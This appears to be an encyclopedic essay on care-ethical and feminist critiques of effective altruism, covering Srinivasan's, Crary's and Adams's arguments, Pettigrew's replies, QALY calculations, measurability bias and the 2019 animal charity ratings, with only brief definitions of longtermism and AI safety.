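# Feminist and care-ethical critiques of effective altruism and their bearing on AI safety

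## Effective altruism, care ethics and the three critical works

Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good per unit of money or time. It began at Oxford in the late 2000s, when two philosophy graduate students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, pledged most of their future earnings to charity and tried to work out where the money would help most. In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to charity, and in 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that EA's first causes were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. By the time she wrote, EA groups were directing more than $400 million a year. Effective altruists later took up research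 on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and EA donors became important funders of it.

Antonin Broi observes in *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics* that some of the most vocal criticism of effective altruism has come from supporters of care ethics. Care ethics is a family of moral theories, largely from feminist philosophy, that start from relationships, dependence and attention to particular people. Other feminist critics start from a theory of how people come to know what is valuable, or from politics. Most of the argument appears in three works: Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), Crary's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) and *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection that Crary edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen. The three works have different premises, so a reply to one may not answer another. Readers can easily mistake them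 for a single case because Crary quotes Srinivasan, who also wrote the foreword to the collection.

### How effective altruists choose causes

MacAskill set out the method for general readers in *Doing Good Better* (2015), the book that Srinivasan reviewed. He starts from impartiality, the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them and however close they are to the person acting. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the principle its best-known illustration in 1972. Almost everyone would condemn a man who let a child drown to keep his clothes clean, and Singer asked why it should matter if the dying child is thousands of miles away. The editors of the 2023 collection count impartiality among EA's central commitments. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, denies that impartiality is a central commitment of EA.

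A donor who wants to compare strangers with unlike troubles needs a common measure. MacAskill proposes the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health; a year of illness or disability counts as some fraction of 1. On the scale he uses, a year with AIDS and no antiretroviral drugs counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on the drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. Srinivasan works through a choice between two patients. Antiretrovirals would raise a 40-year-old AIDS patient's quality of life by 0.4 for the five years she would have lived anyway, and would give her five more years at 0.9:

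(0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 QALYs

The other patient is blind, 20 years old and likely to live to 70. A cure would lift each of his remaining fifty years from 0.4 to 1:

0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs

So someone who could treat only one of them would do more good by curing the blind man. A donor also has to consider the price. The cure yields about 4.6 times as many QALYs as the drugs, but if it cost ten times as much, the money would do more good spent on the drugs.

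The weights come from patients' own reports, which Srinivasan finds a little worrying. Dialysis patients rate a year of their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Perhaps dialysis is less bad than outsiders think, or perhaps it is so bad that patients forget what health was like. The gap is large enough to matter, since replacing ten years of dialysis with ten years of full health would gain 4.4 QALYs on the patients' figure and 6.1 on the outsiders'.

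MacAskill adds two further steps for deciding where to give money or work. One is to think at the margin, which means asking how much an extra pound or worker adds to what others already do. Doctors in rich countries save many lives on average, but there are already enough of them to do most of the life-saving work, so one more adds little. MacAskill estimates that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much as a doctor in the UK.

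The other step is to guess what would have happened anyway, though nobody can check the guess. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a forty-year career, or 10,950 QALYs at 36.5 per life. If she had stayed away, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of those people. If she went into finance instead and gave $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-coated bed nets, forty years of donations would save around 580 people who would otherwise have died, at MacAskill's figure of $3,400 per life. MacAskill once used the same reasoning to set aside the harm that a donor might do in a bank, since another banker would have done it in her place. He and his colleagues later backed away from this argument because there is good economic reason to think that a new recruit to banking adds to the number of bankers.

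Effective altruists apply the same habits to whole problems in cause prioritization, which ranks problems by how much good an extra unit of money or effort would do. Crary reports a simple example from Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA group that rates animal charities. For every dog or cat that a shelter puts down, people kill 3,400 farm animals, yet donors give only a small fraction of their pro-animal money to groups that work on industrial farming. An extra pound given to those groups should therefore do more good.

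Effective altruists usually reason as consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends on the value of its consequences. (Utilitarians are the consequentialists who count only well-being.) Philosophers dispute whether effective altruists have to reason this way. MacAskill allows that they could count justice or self-determination as goods alongside health, and Jeff McMahan has called EA independent of any theoretical commitments. Crary says McMahan is wrong, because anyone who speaks of "the most good" already assumes a standpoint from which one can compare all goods. The question is also practical. As Berkey (2020) notes in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, EA is a social movement as well as a set of ideas, so its members must decide which ideas a person has to accept to belong.

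### Longtermism and AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, or the main one. A person can reach it from impartiality by treating distance in time like distance in space, so that people not yet born count as much as people alive now. Barring a catastrophe, there will be far more people in the future than are alive today. Longtermists are therefore concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term, has estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future, assuming that humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to upload minds to computers. On that estimate, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction would do more expected good than helping people alive now. As early as 2015, Srinivasan wrote that AI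 was the existential risk effective altruists worried about most.

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions. In this dispute, AI ethics means work on harms such as bias, loss of privacy, exploitation of labour and environmental damage. The two fields overlap in subject matter but often involve different people and funders.

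### What care ethicists hold

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces the theory mostly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, both writing in the 1980s. Gilligan was an associate of Lawrence Kohlberg, who ranked people by stages of moral reasoning, with an ethic of justice at the top. An early finding was that girls generally scored lower than boys on his scale, and Gilligan suspected that the scale was flawed. The women she interviewed about real dilemmas, including abortion, talked more about conflicting responsibilities than competing rights. She described their way of thinking as "contextual and narrative rather than formal and abstract".

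Noddings was wary of formal methods for a related reason. She wrote in 2002 that in highly mathematical schemes, people get absorbed in "the intricacies of the game instead of the plight of real people". EA did not exist yet, but a reader of Noddings would likely raise the same objection to the QALY sums above.

Tronto (1987), in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, argued that feminists should stop describing care ethics as a women's morality. The evidence for a difference between the sexes was thin. Most of the studies in one large review found none, though Gilligan objected that those studies tested only reasoning about justice. Tronto suspected that social position might explain the pattern better than sex, and pointed to interviews in which Black, Chicano and Native American speakers voiced similar concerns. She also warned that a society that takes men as the norm will see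 a separate women's morality as a lesser one. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she argued for care as a political concept. Some feminists remained unpersuaded, including Onora O'Neill, who warned that an emphasis on caring could help send women back to "the nursery and the kitchen".

Virginia Held gives the fullest account of how care ethics differs from Kantian and utilitarian theories. In *Care and Justice in the Global Context* (2004), she argues that Kantians and utilitarians see the self on one side and everyone on the other, and hardly notice what lies between. For example, a mother looking after her child is often pursuing an interest the two of them share, rather than her own interest or the child's as something opposed to hers. Held still thinks that parents should treat their children fairly and that justice should come first in courts of law, but she denies that a judge's impartial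 outlook is the right model for all of moral life.

Stephanie Collins has boiled this literature down to four claims, which she sets out in *Care Ethics*:

- Deliberation should include sympathy and direct attention to the particulars of the case.
- People should treat relationships as models for the rest of morality, preserve or form them, and accept weighty duties from them, to the extent that the relationships have value to those in them.
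- People should have caring attitudes, so that their feelings and decisions respond to how things are going for beings with interests.
- People should act with the intention of meeting the interests of others, and their needs above all.

The condition in the second claim excludes relationships such as abusive marriages. Under the fourth claim, the quality of care depends partly on its results, which may surprise readers who expect care ethicists to be indifferent to them. If two people each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet, but one hits traffic and arrives too late, Collins says that they deserve equal praise but that the one who arrived in time gave better care. Held also requires carers to consider how effectively they meet needs. Collins leaves room for principles too, because a nurse may feel sympathy for several patients at once and still has to divide her time among them.

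Care ethics can extend to distant strangers, so it is not a licence to favour one's family. Held thinks that people can develop caring relations with those who suffer deprivation on the other side of the world, and she wants states to pay for care that women have traditionally given unpaid. She also says that when people in the global North help, they should "listen and understand, as in friendship, rather than bestow limited benevolence". Collins explains how a theory built on relationships can apply to strangers. If a relationship would be valuable to the people in it, they have a reason to form it, and contributing to institutions that benefit a poor person far away can count as forming one.

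Collins also offers a "dependency principle": if an important interest is going unfulfilled, and you can fulfil it without sacrificing too much, you have a responsibility to do so. This principle would oblige a passer-by to rescue Singer's drowning child, and it applies at any distance. But it doesn't tell you to rank all the people you could help and start with those at the top, which is the step that makes someone an effective altruist.

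### Where the three works come from

Srinivasan's review appeared in the *London Review of Books* on 24 September 2015. It covers most of what the movement then did, from bed nets to career advice, and discusses AI in connection with a conference that summer at Google's headquarters, where existential risk took up much of the programme. Srinivasan is not against giving, and halfway through MacAskill's book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. Her philosophical objection is that people have to act from their own point of view, whereas MacAskill wants to judge from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Her political objection is that effective altruists take the world as given and don't ask how power works in it.

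None of this is care ethics, and she never invokes it in the review. Crary, in her notes, places her closer to Bernard Williams, who argued from the 1970s on that an impartial standpoint forces people to set aside the relationships and practices they value most.

Crary's article came out in the Summer 2021 issue of *Radical Philosophy*. It grew out of a meeting in Miami in February 2020 at which animal advocates described how EA had disparaged their work and cost them funding. Crary gave an early version that June in a talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020). The article draws its cases from animal advocacy and does not discuss AI. Crary adopts an institutional critique from economists and political theorists, who charge that EA favours small measurable interventions and neglects the institutions that cause suffering. She adds a philosophical critique, arguing that nobody can recognise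 values from a detached standpoint and that "the most good" is therefore a confused idea. Her composite critique combines the two, holding that a detached method cannot assess efforts at social change and that better metrics will not repair it.

The philosophical part goes back to G.E.M. Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War. Crary credits them with making it possible to argue that words like "cruel" or "just" pick out real patterns in the world, which only a person with the right sensibilities can see. On this view, someone with no feel for cruelty could know every neutral fact about an act and still not see that it was cruel.

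Crary also finds support in feminist, anti-racist and anti-colonial writing on knowledge. Much of it is close to standpoint epistemology, the view that people subject to an injustice often have knowledge of it that others lack. Her third source is the critique of capitalism, and this is where she cites "theorists of care", alongside eco-feminists and Marxists. She cites them for the claim that the wealth of the global North depends on treating women's reproductive labour and poor people's care work as free, an economic claim that one could accept while rejecting everything Held argues.

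*The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* is a 2023 collection from Oxford University Press, which bills it as the first book-length critique of EA. Most of the book is narrower than its title suggests. By reviewer Daniel Weltman's count, eleven of the seventeen chapters are about animal ethics, and seven of those deal only with EA's approach to animals and the charities that serve them. Only chapters 6 and 15 and the editors' coda discuss longtermism. Weltman found no discussion of EA's work for people now living. Pettigrew thinks that nearly all the objections, if they succeed at all, would apply equally to that work. That may be right, and some may also apply to AI safety, but outside those two chapters and the coda, readers have to work out the connection themselves.

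The label "care ethics" best fits Adams's chapter 9, "A Feminist Ethics of Care Critique of Effective Altruism". Other contributors argue from Christian ethics or from years of organising in Black neighbourhoods. Pettigrew lists six chapters in which EA clashes with care ethics, including chapter 16, which reproduces Crary's article. The label fits Crary only loosely, which matters when assessing Broi's argument that EA and care ethics are largely compatible. If Broi is right, Adams's critique faces some difficulty, but Crary could accept his argument and still hold that "the most good" is a confused idea, and Srinivasan's complaint about power would be unaffected.

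## Does impartial ranking leave out what relationships require?

### The friend, the hospital and the mother

Suppose that a friend is grieving, and you could either spend the evening consoling her or work a few extra hours and give the money to an effective charity. Srinivasan argues that a utilitarian would have to tell you to work. The calculation does favour working. If you earned £60, and it costs about £4,000 to save a child's life, your donation would cover 1.5% of that cost, which is equivalent to about 200 days of healthy life at MacAskill's figure of 36.5 QALYs per life saved. Few people could claim that an evening's company did them that much good.

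Effective altruists who only ask people to do a lot of good would let you stay with a friend in distress, provided you did enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan objects that the reason to stay is your friend's distress, whether or not you have done enough elsewhere. She adds that every decent person already thinks we should try to make things better, so an effective altruist who asks for no more than that has little new to offer. *Solidarity Over Charity*, which recommends mutual aid in place of EA, accordingly criticizes only effective altruists who think people are morally obliged to do the most good possible.

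Srinivasan takes another case from MacAskill's book, his visit to the Hamlin Fistula Hospital in Addis Ababa, which treats women with a debilitating childbirth injury. He hugged some of the patients, and they thanked him for coming. He later decided against giving to the Fistula Foundation, the hospital's main charitable backer, because he could help more people by giving elsewhere. He reasoned that favouring these women would have been unfair to the people he could help elsewhere, and that it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close. Srinivasan replies that it is just as arbitrary who our family, friends and neighbours are. She thinks a chance connection can come to matter morally once it becomes part of someone's life, and perhaps even through a hug or a word of thanks.

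Srinivasan's argument is weakest where it relies on the hug. If one visit gave MacAskill a strong duty to the women he met, then who got treatment would depend on where rich visitors happened to travel. Care ethicists don't have to accept such a duty. On Collins's account, relationships create weighty duties to the extent that they have value to the people in them, so a friend has a far stronger claim than someone you met once. Srinivasan also asks whether it isn't equally unfair that these women have a condition that costs too much to be "worth" funding. It probably is, but a donor who paid for their treatment would leave someone else in the same position.

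Carol Adams's chapter in the 2023 collection discusses a case that is more awkward for effective altruists because it concerns Peter Singer. Singer paid for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. In 1999, before EA existed, an interviewer asked him how he reconciled this with his ethics, and he conceded that he could probably have used the money better. Adams thinks he was right to pay but wrong to disown the decision. In her view, he acted on reasons that belong to care ethics but couldn't recognise them. She notes that his mother had once cared for him and says he could simply have answered, "I care about my mother and have a responsibility to help her".

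Other contributors extend the point to animals. Pettigrew reports in his review of the book that Krista Hiddema defends spending the $600,000 needed to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. At MacAskill's price of $3,400 per life, that money would save about 176 people. The book's editors object that EA funders support animal sanctuaries on condition that they also do some further good, such as inspiring visitors to support more effective animal charities. They say this denies the value of care by treating it as a means to something else. A funder could answer that the staff still look after the animals, whatever the donor's motive. The complaint has more force where the condition changes the care, as it would if a sanctuary had to cut its vet's hours to pay for tours.

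### Crary's philosophical critique

An effective altruist could treat these cases as exceptions to a sound method. Crary thinks that the method itself is confused. Her argument, which she gives in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* and more plainly in her 2020 talk, runs roughly like this:

1. To say which action does the most good, a person has to compare the outcomes of all the alternatives in a single judgement, from a detached standpoint.
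2. Nobody can recognise values from a detached standpoint. They are part of the world, but only people with a developed sensibility can see them.
3. To act rightly is to respond with that sensibility to the circumstances. Sometimes they call for benevolence, which aims at other people's well-being, and sometimes for justice, which aims at giving people their due.
4. Benevolence and justice can conflict. Someone who rightly follows justice has not produced a morally worse result, because morality contains no further scale on which the result could be worse.
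5. "The most good", as a measure of all actions, is therefore an empty phrase.

The fourth step comes from Philippa Foot. Scheffler (1985) explains that Foot thought consequentialism was bound to seem compelling once people accepted the apparently innocent idea that some states of affairs are simply better than others in the sense consequentialists need. Foot agreed that benevolent people can sensibly say it is better if a famine ends, because they aim at the good of others. But she insisted that this aim is one part of morality, not an outside standard for judging everything people do. Voorhoeve describes her as returning the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, for what a benevolent person should want.

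Suppose a company has poisoned a village's well and owes the villagers compensation, but its directors notice that the money would save more lives if spent on bed nets in another country. Most consequentialists would see at least some reason to buy the nets, and to justify paying the villagers they would have to explain what outweighs it. On Foot's view, the directors owe the villagers the money, so they may not spend it on someone else out of benevolence, and they don't have to apologise for choosing a worse outcome.

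Effective altruists have often mistaken this argument for Bernard Williams's older complaint that the impartial standpoint threatens people's integrity by cutting them off from what they value most. According to Crary, McMahan and Singer take Williams to be urging people to protect their integrity even if that means doing the wrong thing, and they find this self-indulgent. Worrying about one's integrity does seem self-indulgent while children are dying of malaria. Crary grants that this reading of Williams is common, and that few critics of EA have been precise enough to rule it out.

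Her own objection is that people who step back from all their attachments lose the means of finding out what matters, and then read into morality whatever position they already favour. The self-indulgence reply does not answer this, because it assumes that effective altruists have identified the right thing to do.

The argument relies heavily on the second step, which many philosophers would reject. Crary acknowledges that her critique depends on rejecting a view of reason that has organised much of academic philosophy for more than half a century. She suspects that the view has lasted partly for ideological reasons, but that wouldn't make it false. Sensibilities can also go wrong. Law (2025) notes that people tend to help those who are close, familiar and similar to them, and even judge it morally wrong to help distant strangers when people closer to them lose out. These tendencies may partly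 reflect insight into what relationships require and partly reflect prejudice. Crary answers that appreciating marginalised people's suffering should shape how we see. That would correct some biases, but it wouldn't settle how much a donor should do for her mother and how much for a stranger.

The second step also doesn't show that values can't be compared. You may need a trained ear to hear that a pianist is playing well, but people with trained ears regularly rank pianists. Likewise, someone who can recognise cruelty may also be able to tell which of two acts is crueller. So the case against "the most good" has to rest on Foot's claim about benevolence.

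### Ranking within benevolence

Even if benevolence is one proper end among others, a donor can still ask how best to pursue it. Suppose she has £1,000 to spare, owes it to nobody in particular, and wants to protect children from malaria. Two charities hand out the same nets in similar places, but one does it at half the cost. She can choose the cheaper one without taking the point of view of the universe. She only has to want more children to be safe, which is what Foot would expect of a benevolent person.

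Foot's own examples support this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* recounts, she thought that someone who means well but never bothers to learn basic first aid is lacking in charity, since a benevolent person takes the trouble to find out how to help. She also held that if a drug could save either one patient or five others who needed less of it, a doctor may give it to the five, but may not withhold a drug from one patient to use his organs to save five people. For Foot, then, a helper may decide by numbers, but only within the limits set by other people's rights. Her argument didn't turn her against organised aid. The memoir *Philippa Ruth Foot* describes her long involvement with Oxfam, which took her on a month-long visit to its projects in India when she was well into her eighties.

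Crary could reply that the donor had to use moral judgement before she started counting, to see that the situation called for benevolence and that nobody had a prior claim on the money. That is right, and she also has to judge what counts as a benefit. QALY weights don't settle this, as shown by the gap between dialysis patients' ratings of their lives and outsiders' guesses. But once she has made those judgements, Foot's argument doesn't rule out comparing the two charities.

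So Crary's argument does not rule out every charity ranking, but it is much stronger against a ranking that covers every cause. A malaria charity tries to improve people's health, while a campaign to recover stolen wages tries to get workers their due, and on Foot's view there is no common total of goodness that a donor could use to choose between them. MacAskill's suggestion that effective altruists could count justice as a further good would not satisfy her. If justice were just one good added to the rest, a large enough gain in the others could outweigh anyone's rights, including those of the patient with the useful organs.

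An effective altruist could instead accept the narrower principle that people should first give others what they are due, then do as much good as possible with what is left. How big a concession this is depends on how much is left. If rich people owe a large part of their wealth to the poor as a matter of justice, then much of what they call charity is repayment of a debt, and they aren't free to send it wherever it would improve health the most.

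### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew, who has given part of his income to GiveWell's recommended charities for years, thinks that the dispute over impartiality is largely beside the point. Effective altruists ask the globally wealthy to give away a proportion of their money, and to give it to, say, a malaria charity rather than the local community centre. Neither request requires strict impartiality. If you count a neighbour's interests *w* times as much as a stranger's, you still have reason to help the stranger whenever

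benefit to the stranger > *w* × benefit to the neighbour

A pound often does so much more for someone in extreme poverty that the inequality holds even when *w* is large. MacAskill's rule of thumb is that money does a hundred times more good in a poor country. By that rule, you would have reason to prefer the community centre only if you counted your neighbours more than a hundred times as much as strangers.

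The same reasoning is less comfortable when applied to a parent. Pettigrew puts the average cost of a UK nursing home at £800 a week, or £208,000 over five years, which he rounds to £200,000. Effective altruists estimate that £4,000 can prevent one child's death, so this sum would prevent fifty. He doesn't know what Singer spent, so these figures only illustrate the choice. At 36.5 QALYs per life, the fifty children's lives are worth 1,825 QALYs. Five years of care could give one patient at most 5 QALYs, and only if she was in full health with the care and her life had no value without it. A son who justified the expense by giving extra weight to his mother's well-being would have to count it at least 365 times as much as a stranger's.

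Pettigrew says that it was perhaps permissible for Singer to pay, but that his hesitation over the figures is understandable. He thinks Singer would accept everything Adams says about his responsibility to his mother, and would add that he also had fifty children to consider.

Adams could refuse to do the multiplication. A son who makes sure that his mother isn't left alone and confused usually does so because he thinks looking after her is his job, not because he has applied a multiplier of 365 to her comfort. But unless this duty is unlimited, there is some price at which he should stop paying. Collins's dependency principle also has a limit, since it asks people to meet an important need only if they can do so without sacrificing too much. A care ethicist might say that Singer owed his mother decent care at any reasonable cost, but not every comfort that money could buy. Pettigrew's £200,000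 covers the whole cost of a nursing home, whereas many families have to decide how much to add to care that is already adequate. The case for helping the fifty children instead is much stronger when the money would only buy extra comforts.

Pettigrew also follows Nikhil Venkatesh's reading of Williams, on which a utilitarian can never commit herself to anything except utilitarianism. She can't promise to care for her brother whatever happens, because she might one day have to choose between him and many children. Pettigrew says that knowing his family would save fifty lives rather than help him wouldn't spoil his relationship with them, provided they rarely faced the choice. But rich people face it all the time, because their money can do a lot for the poor.

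He allows that this may count against utilitarianism, but says it doesn't help care ethics either. In a more equal world, people could look after those close to them and do little harm, but in this one rich people mostly know other rich people, so they perpetuate inequality if they spend their money only on their own circle. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks care can stop at the people she knows, but Held doesn't think that, and Adams's defence of one son's decision doesn't commit her to it. Both could support heavy taxes on the rich and still say that Singer should have paid for his mother.

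Several contributors suspect that effective altruists feel too little. One of them, pattrice jones, warns that the "calculating dispassion" of EA can make people callous. But the effective altruists Pettigrew has met seem to him to feel more dismay than most people at the suffering of strangers, and no less at the suffering of those they love. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls this "levelling-up impartiality". Adams accuses Singer of taking the view from nowhere, but Pettigrew suggests that many effective altruists try instead to take the "view from everywhere". People who sympathise with everyone who suffers, but can't help them all, need some way to choose whom to help.

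This is one philosopher's impression of his acquaintances, but some research points in the same direction. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, 2025) compared empathy and reasoning across groups of exceptional altruists and found that the two work together. That counts against the idea that people who calculate must be cold, but it doesn't show that a grant-maker with a spreadsheet will notice what a sanctuary worker notices.

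Pettigrew then argues that effective altruists often live by care ethics. But he cites only three of Collins's four claims, leaving out the one Adams relies on, which is about relationships and the duties they create. An effective altruist can act on the other three while giving her mother's suffering no more weight than a stranger's.

Chappell is much harsher about the book. He complains that its contributors describe the harm EA does to activists but never seriously compare it with the gains to the animals or people the charities serve. He says the word "trade-off" never appears in the book. The charge is fair against a writer who praises the $600,000 spent on Esther and doesn't mention what else the money could have done. But Chappell overreached with at least one contributor, Matthew Halteman, who pointed out that his chapter discusses the opportunity costs of EA's long-shot investments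 and the interests of future generations. Chappell apologised and withdrew the passage about him. Still, the critics need to explain how to choose when money runs out. Srinivasan doesn't say how many evenings a person may spend with friends, and Adams doesn't say what Singer should have done if the care had cost ten times as much. They might answer that no formula exists and people have to judge each case, but those judgments would still involve trade-offs.

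### Attempts at reconciliation

Liu (2025) reports in *Beyond efficiency* that Singer himself accepts that parents have special responsibilities to their children, because children need loving parents and nobody can love a child without caring more about her than about others. He does not think these responsibilities extend to buying the latest toys or throwing extravagant birthday parties. This comes close to what many care ethicists would say about a child's upbringing. But Singer justifies parental love by its benefits to children, and a care ethicist could reply that a father should sit up with his sick daughter because she is his daughter, even if a hired nurse would do her as much good.

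Broi goes furthest towards agreement. He asks whether care ethics offers a compelling critique of EA "at the ethical level", and argues that the two are largely compatible, and may even be complementary or converging. This is plausible for much of what people do with their spare money, because care ethicists want help to meet real needs and effective altruists have spent years finding out which charities do that. Broi compares ethical theories, so complaints about how EA organisations treat the groups they fund are a separate matter. A care ethicist could accept that the theories are compatible for most donations and still reject impartial ranking when the donor's own mother needs the money.

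Liu proposes that effective altruists measure success with a "Relational–Qualitative Impact Framework", which keeps measured health gains and adds safeguards for dignity and rights, indicators of well-being and hope, effects on relationships and communities, and the potential for structural change. Her test case is the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Relief agencies counted the meals and litres of water they delivered, while reports of violence against women and girls rose sharply in the camps. Lighting there was poor, and women had to walk far to the latrines. Separate latrines with locks cost only $30 to $60 more each, and women's groups could run night patrols for small stipends, but women-led groups that worked on safety struggled to get funding.

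The agencies were not EA organisations, though Liu says they followed a similar logic. By her account, the locks and patrols were cheap and worked well, so a good impartial evaluator should have funded them too. The example strongly supports asking women in a camp what they fear before deciding what to measure. Unlike the case of Singer's mother, it doesn't put care in conflict with doing the most good.

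To address that conflict, Liu suggests "tiered responsibility", which recognises special duties to family and community within a wider concern for everyone. But she gives no rule for dividing £200,000 between a mother and fifty children. She concedes that care ethics can be partial and hard to scale up, and that it is difficult to reconcile with EA's impartiality. She also worries that effective altruists will absorb care ethics as a "sentimental" supplement to utilitarianism, and the risk seems real. An evaluator could give the evening with the grieving friend a high score for its effect on relationships, and Srinivasan would still object that the score isn't the reason to stay.

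## Does measuring charities by impact hide unjust social structures?

Meals and litres of water are easier to count than a woman's safety on the way to a latrine, and critics of EA see the same problem wherever donors insist on measured results. A charity that hands out bed nets can pick fifty villages at random, leave fifty others without nets, and compare deaths two years later. Nobody can run that trial on a campaign to change a trade treaty, because there is only one treaty, many groups lobby over it at once, and the benefits may take decades to appear. Donors who give only where the evidence is strong will fund the nets, even if the campaign would have done more good.

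Critics call this "measurability bias", and the charge is central to the institutional critique. Crary reports in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* that they consider the bias dangerous because it draws attention away from the political causes of misery and weakens the political means of removing them. Crary (2024) adds that EA attracts so much money partly because it rarely recommends social change. Animal activists still make the complaint. Aan (2026) argues that utilitarian activism produces top-down solutions that suit capital and change nothing fundamental.

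Ranking charities by cost can also disadvantage people who live under injustice, because injustice often makes them more expensive to help. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, discusses an objection that Goldring, the chief executive of Oxfam GB, raised in 2016. A given sum might put many more children in school in Bangladesh than in South Sudan, where the barriers are high, but Goldring said that working only in the cheaper country would abandon the South Sudanese children. Chappell answers that Oxfam can't avoid abandoning somebody. If the same money would educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children out of school. That is hard to fault as advice on spending a fixed sum, but a donor who looks only at the price per child never has to ask why schooling costs so much more in South Sudan, or whether anyone could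 bring the price down.

Many effective altruists concede that the bias exists. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, whom Crary quotes, say that effective altruists must take seriously what coordinated action can do "within and across social movements", and should use history and social, political and economic theory to judge it. Chappell says that if favouring small measurable wins does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for it. He would accept the record of the civil rights movement as evidence for similar activism today. He argues that EA principles recommend systemic change if the evidence as a whole suggests it is more promising, and that otherwise the critics have no basis for preferring it.

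The dilemma is an effective objection to the claim that EA principles forbid political work. It doesn't show that effective altruists are good at judging such work, since a funder can sincerely promise to correct for a bias and still have it.

### The 2019 animal charity ratings

Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine organisations its highest or second-highest rating for 2019. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals. By Crary's count, six of the eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira aimed more at changing the system. The evaluators explained that they were more confident in assessing the short-term impact of welfare reforms than the long-term impact of systems change. Crary sees this as measurability bias. She accepts that the reforms can spare many animals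 pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but thinks they could also help it last.

Crary's count is less clear-cut than it looks. When it announced the ratings, Animal Charity Evaluators (2019) praised the Federation of Indian Animal Protection Organisations, one of her six, for encouraging companies to sell more vegan products and for training activists. It also praised Anima International, another of the six, for finding and supporting local groups. Moving only the Indian federation to the other column would make the split five to three.

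In a chart for donors, Animal Charity Evaluators (2019) listed as a weakness that Compassion in World Farming USA, also one of the six, worked strictly on welfare and didn't argue against using animals for food. The Good Food Institute, which promotes plant-based and lab-grown meat, got the highest rating even though the evaluators had low confidence in their estimate of its impact and didn't know when lab-grown meat would compete on price. Evaluators who cared only about what they could measure would probably not have chosen it. But the institute isn't an obvious example of the change the critics want, because two chapters of the 2023 collection attack promoting such products and collaborating with meat companies.

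The evaluators didn't simply add up scores, either. A reader commented under the announcement that Mercy For Animals had done better than the Indian federation on the separate criteria but had not been recommended. The research director replied that Animal Charity Evaluators had no formula for weighing the criteria, and that staff, leadership and board discussed each case and tried to reach a unanimous decision. This doesn't look much like a detached calculation, though people who decide by discussion can share a bias just as easily.

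Looking at which groups missed out is a better test for bias. The announcement covers four other groups that the evaluators reviewed that year. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court to win legal personhood for animals such as apes and elephants, lost the second-highest rating it had held since 2015, as Crary's account would predict. But the evaluators also passed over Compassion in World Farming International, which campaigns for welfare protections in European law, and Mercy For Animals, which runs corporate campaigns. With so few cases, it is hard to see a pattern.

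Crary also says that the ratings partly defunded groups that scored badly and pushed others to change their missions. Her evidence is what animal advocates told her at the Miami meeting. She says that many keep quiet for fear of offending funders, which may well be true but makes her claim about the ratings hard to check. She also says that EA brought substantial new money to animal advocacy, so showing that it displaced other work would require an estimate of what donors would have given without EA. Animal Charity Evaluators (2020) reported giving out only $560,292 from its own fund in 2019, some of it to the Nonhuman Rights Project. Any large displacement must have come through other donors who followed the ratings, or through much bigger funders such as Open Philanthropy.

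### Outreach in Black communities and eggs in India

Brenda Sanders, who promotes veganism in Black communities, argues in the collection's first chapter that only people who know how activism works in those communities can judge whether hers is effective. As Pettigrew reports, she points out that campaigns for plant-based meat are unlikely to change what people eat in low-income communities of colour, because the products cost too much and the supermarkets that sell them are too far away. Simone de Lima says much the same about Brazilians outside the cities. Crary describes vegan groups that work through churches, local markets and fairs instead of handing out leaflets. It is much harder for a funder to count the people who changed how they cook because of someone they have known for years at a local market than to count leaflets.

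Weltman finds it hard to tell what Sanders is disputing, because Sanders doesn't make clear how effective she thinks her work is. If Sanders thinks it changes more diets per dollar than funders suppose, she accepts EA's main principle and disagrees about the facts. If she thinks funders should support Black communities even when the money would do more good elsewhere, she rejects the principle. A good survey might settle the first disagreement but not the second. Sanders may hold both views. She calls the failure to fund such work racist, which suggests she is objecting to more than a factual mistake. Weltman has the same trouble with several other chapters, including the two on meat alternatives.

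In chapter 4, Andrew deCoriolis, Aaron Gross and their co-authors argue that a cage-free hen on a factory farm is only slightly better off than a caged one, and far worse off than a hen on a traditional Indian farm, where hens roam freely all their lives. Factory farms have not yet taken over everywhere in India. But because campaigners compare cage-free eggs with eggs from caged hens, a conscientious shopper in an Indian city learns to look for the cage-free label and overlooks the traditional egg.

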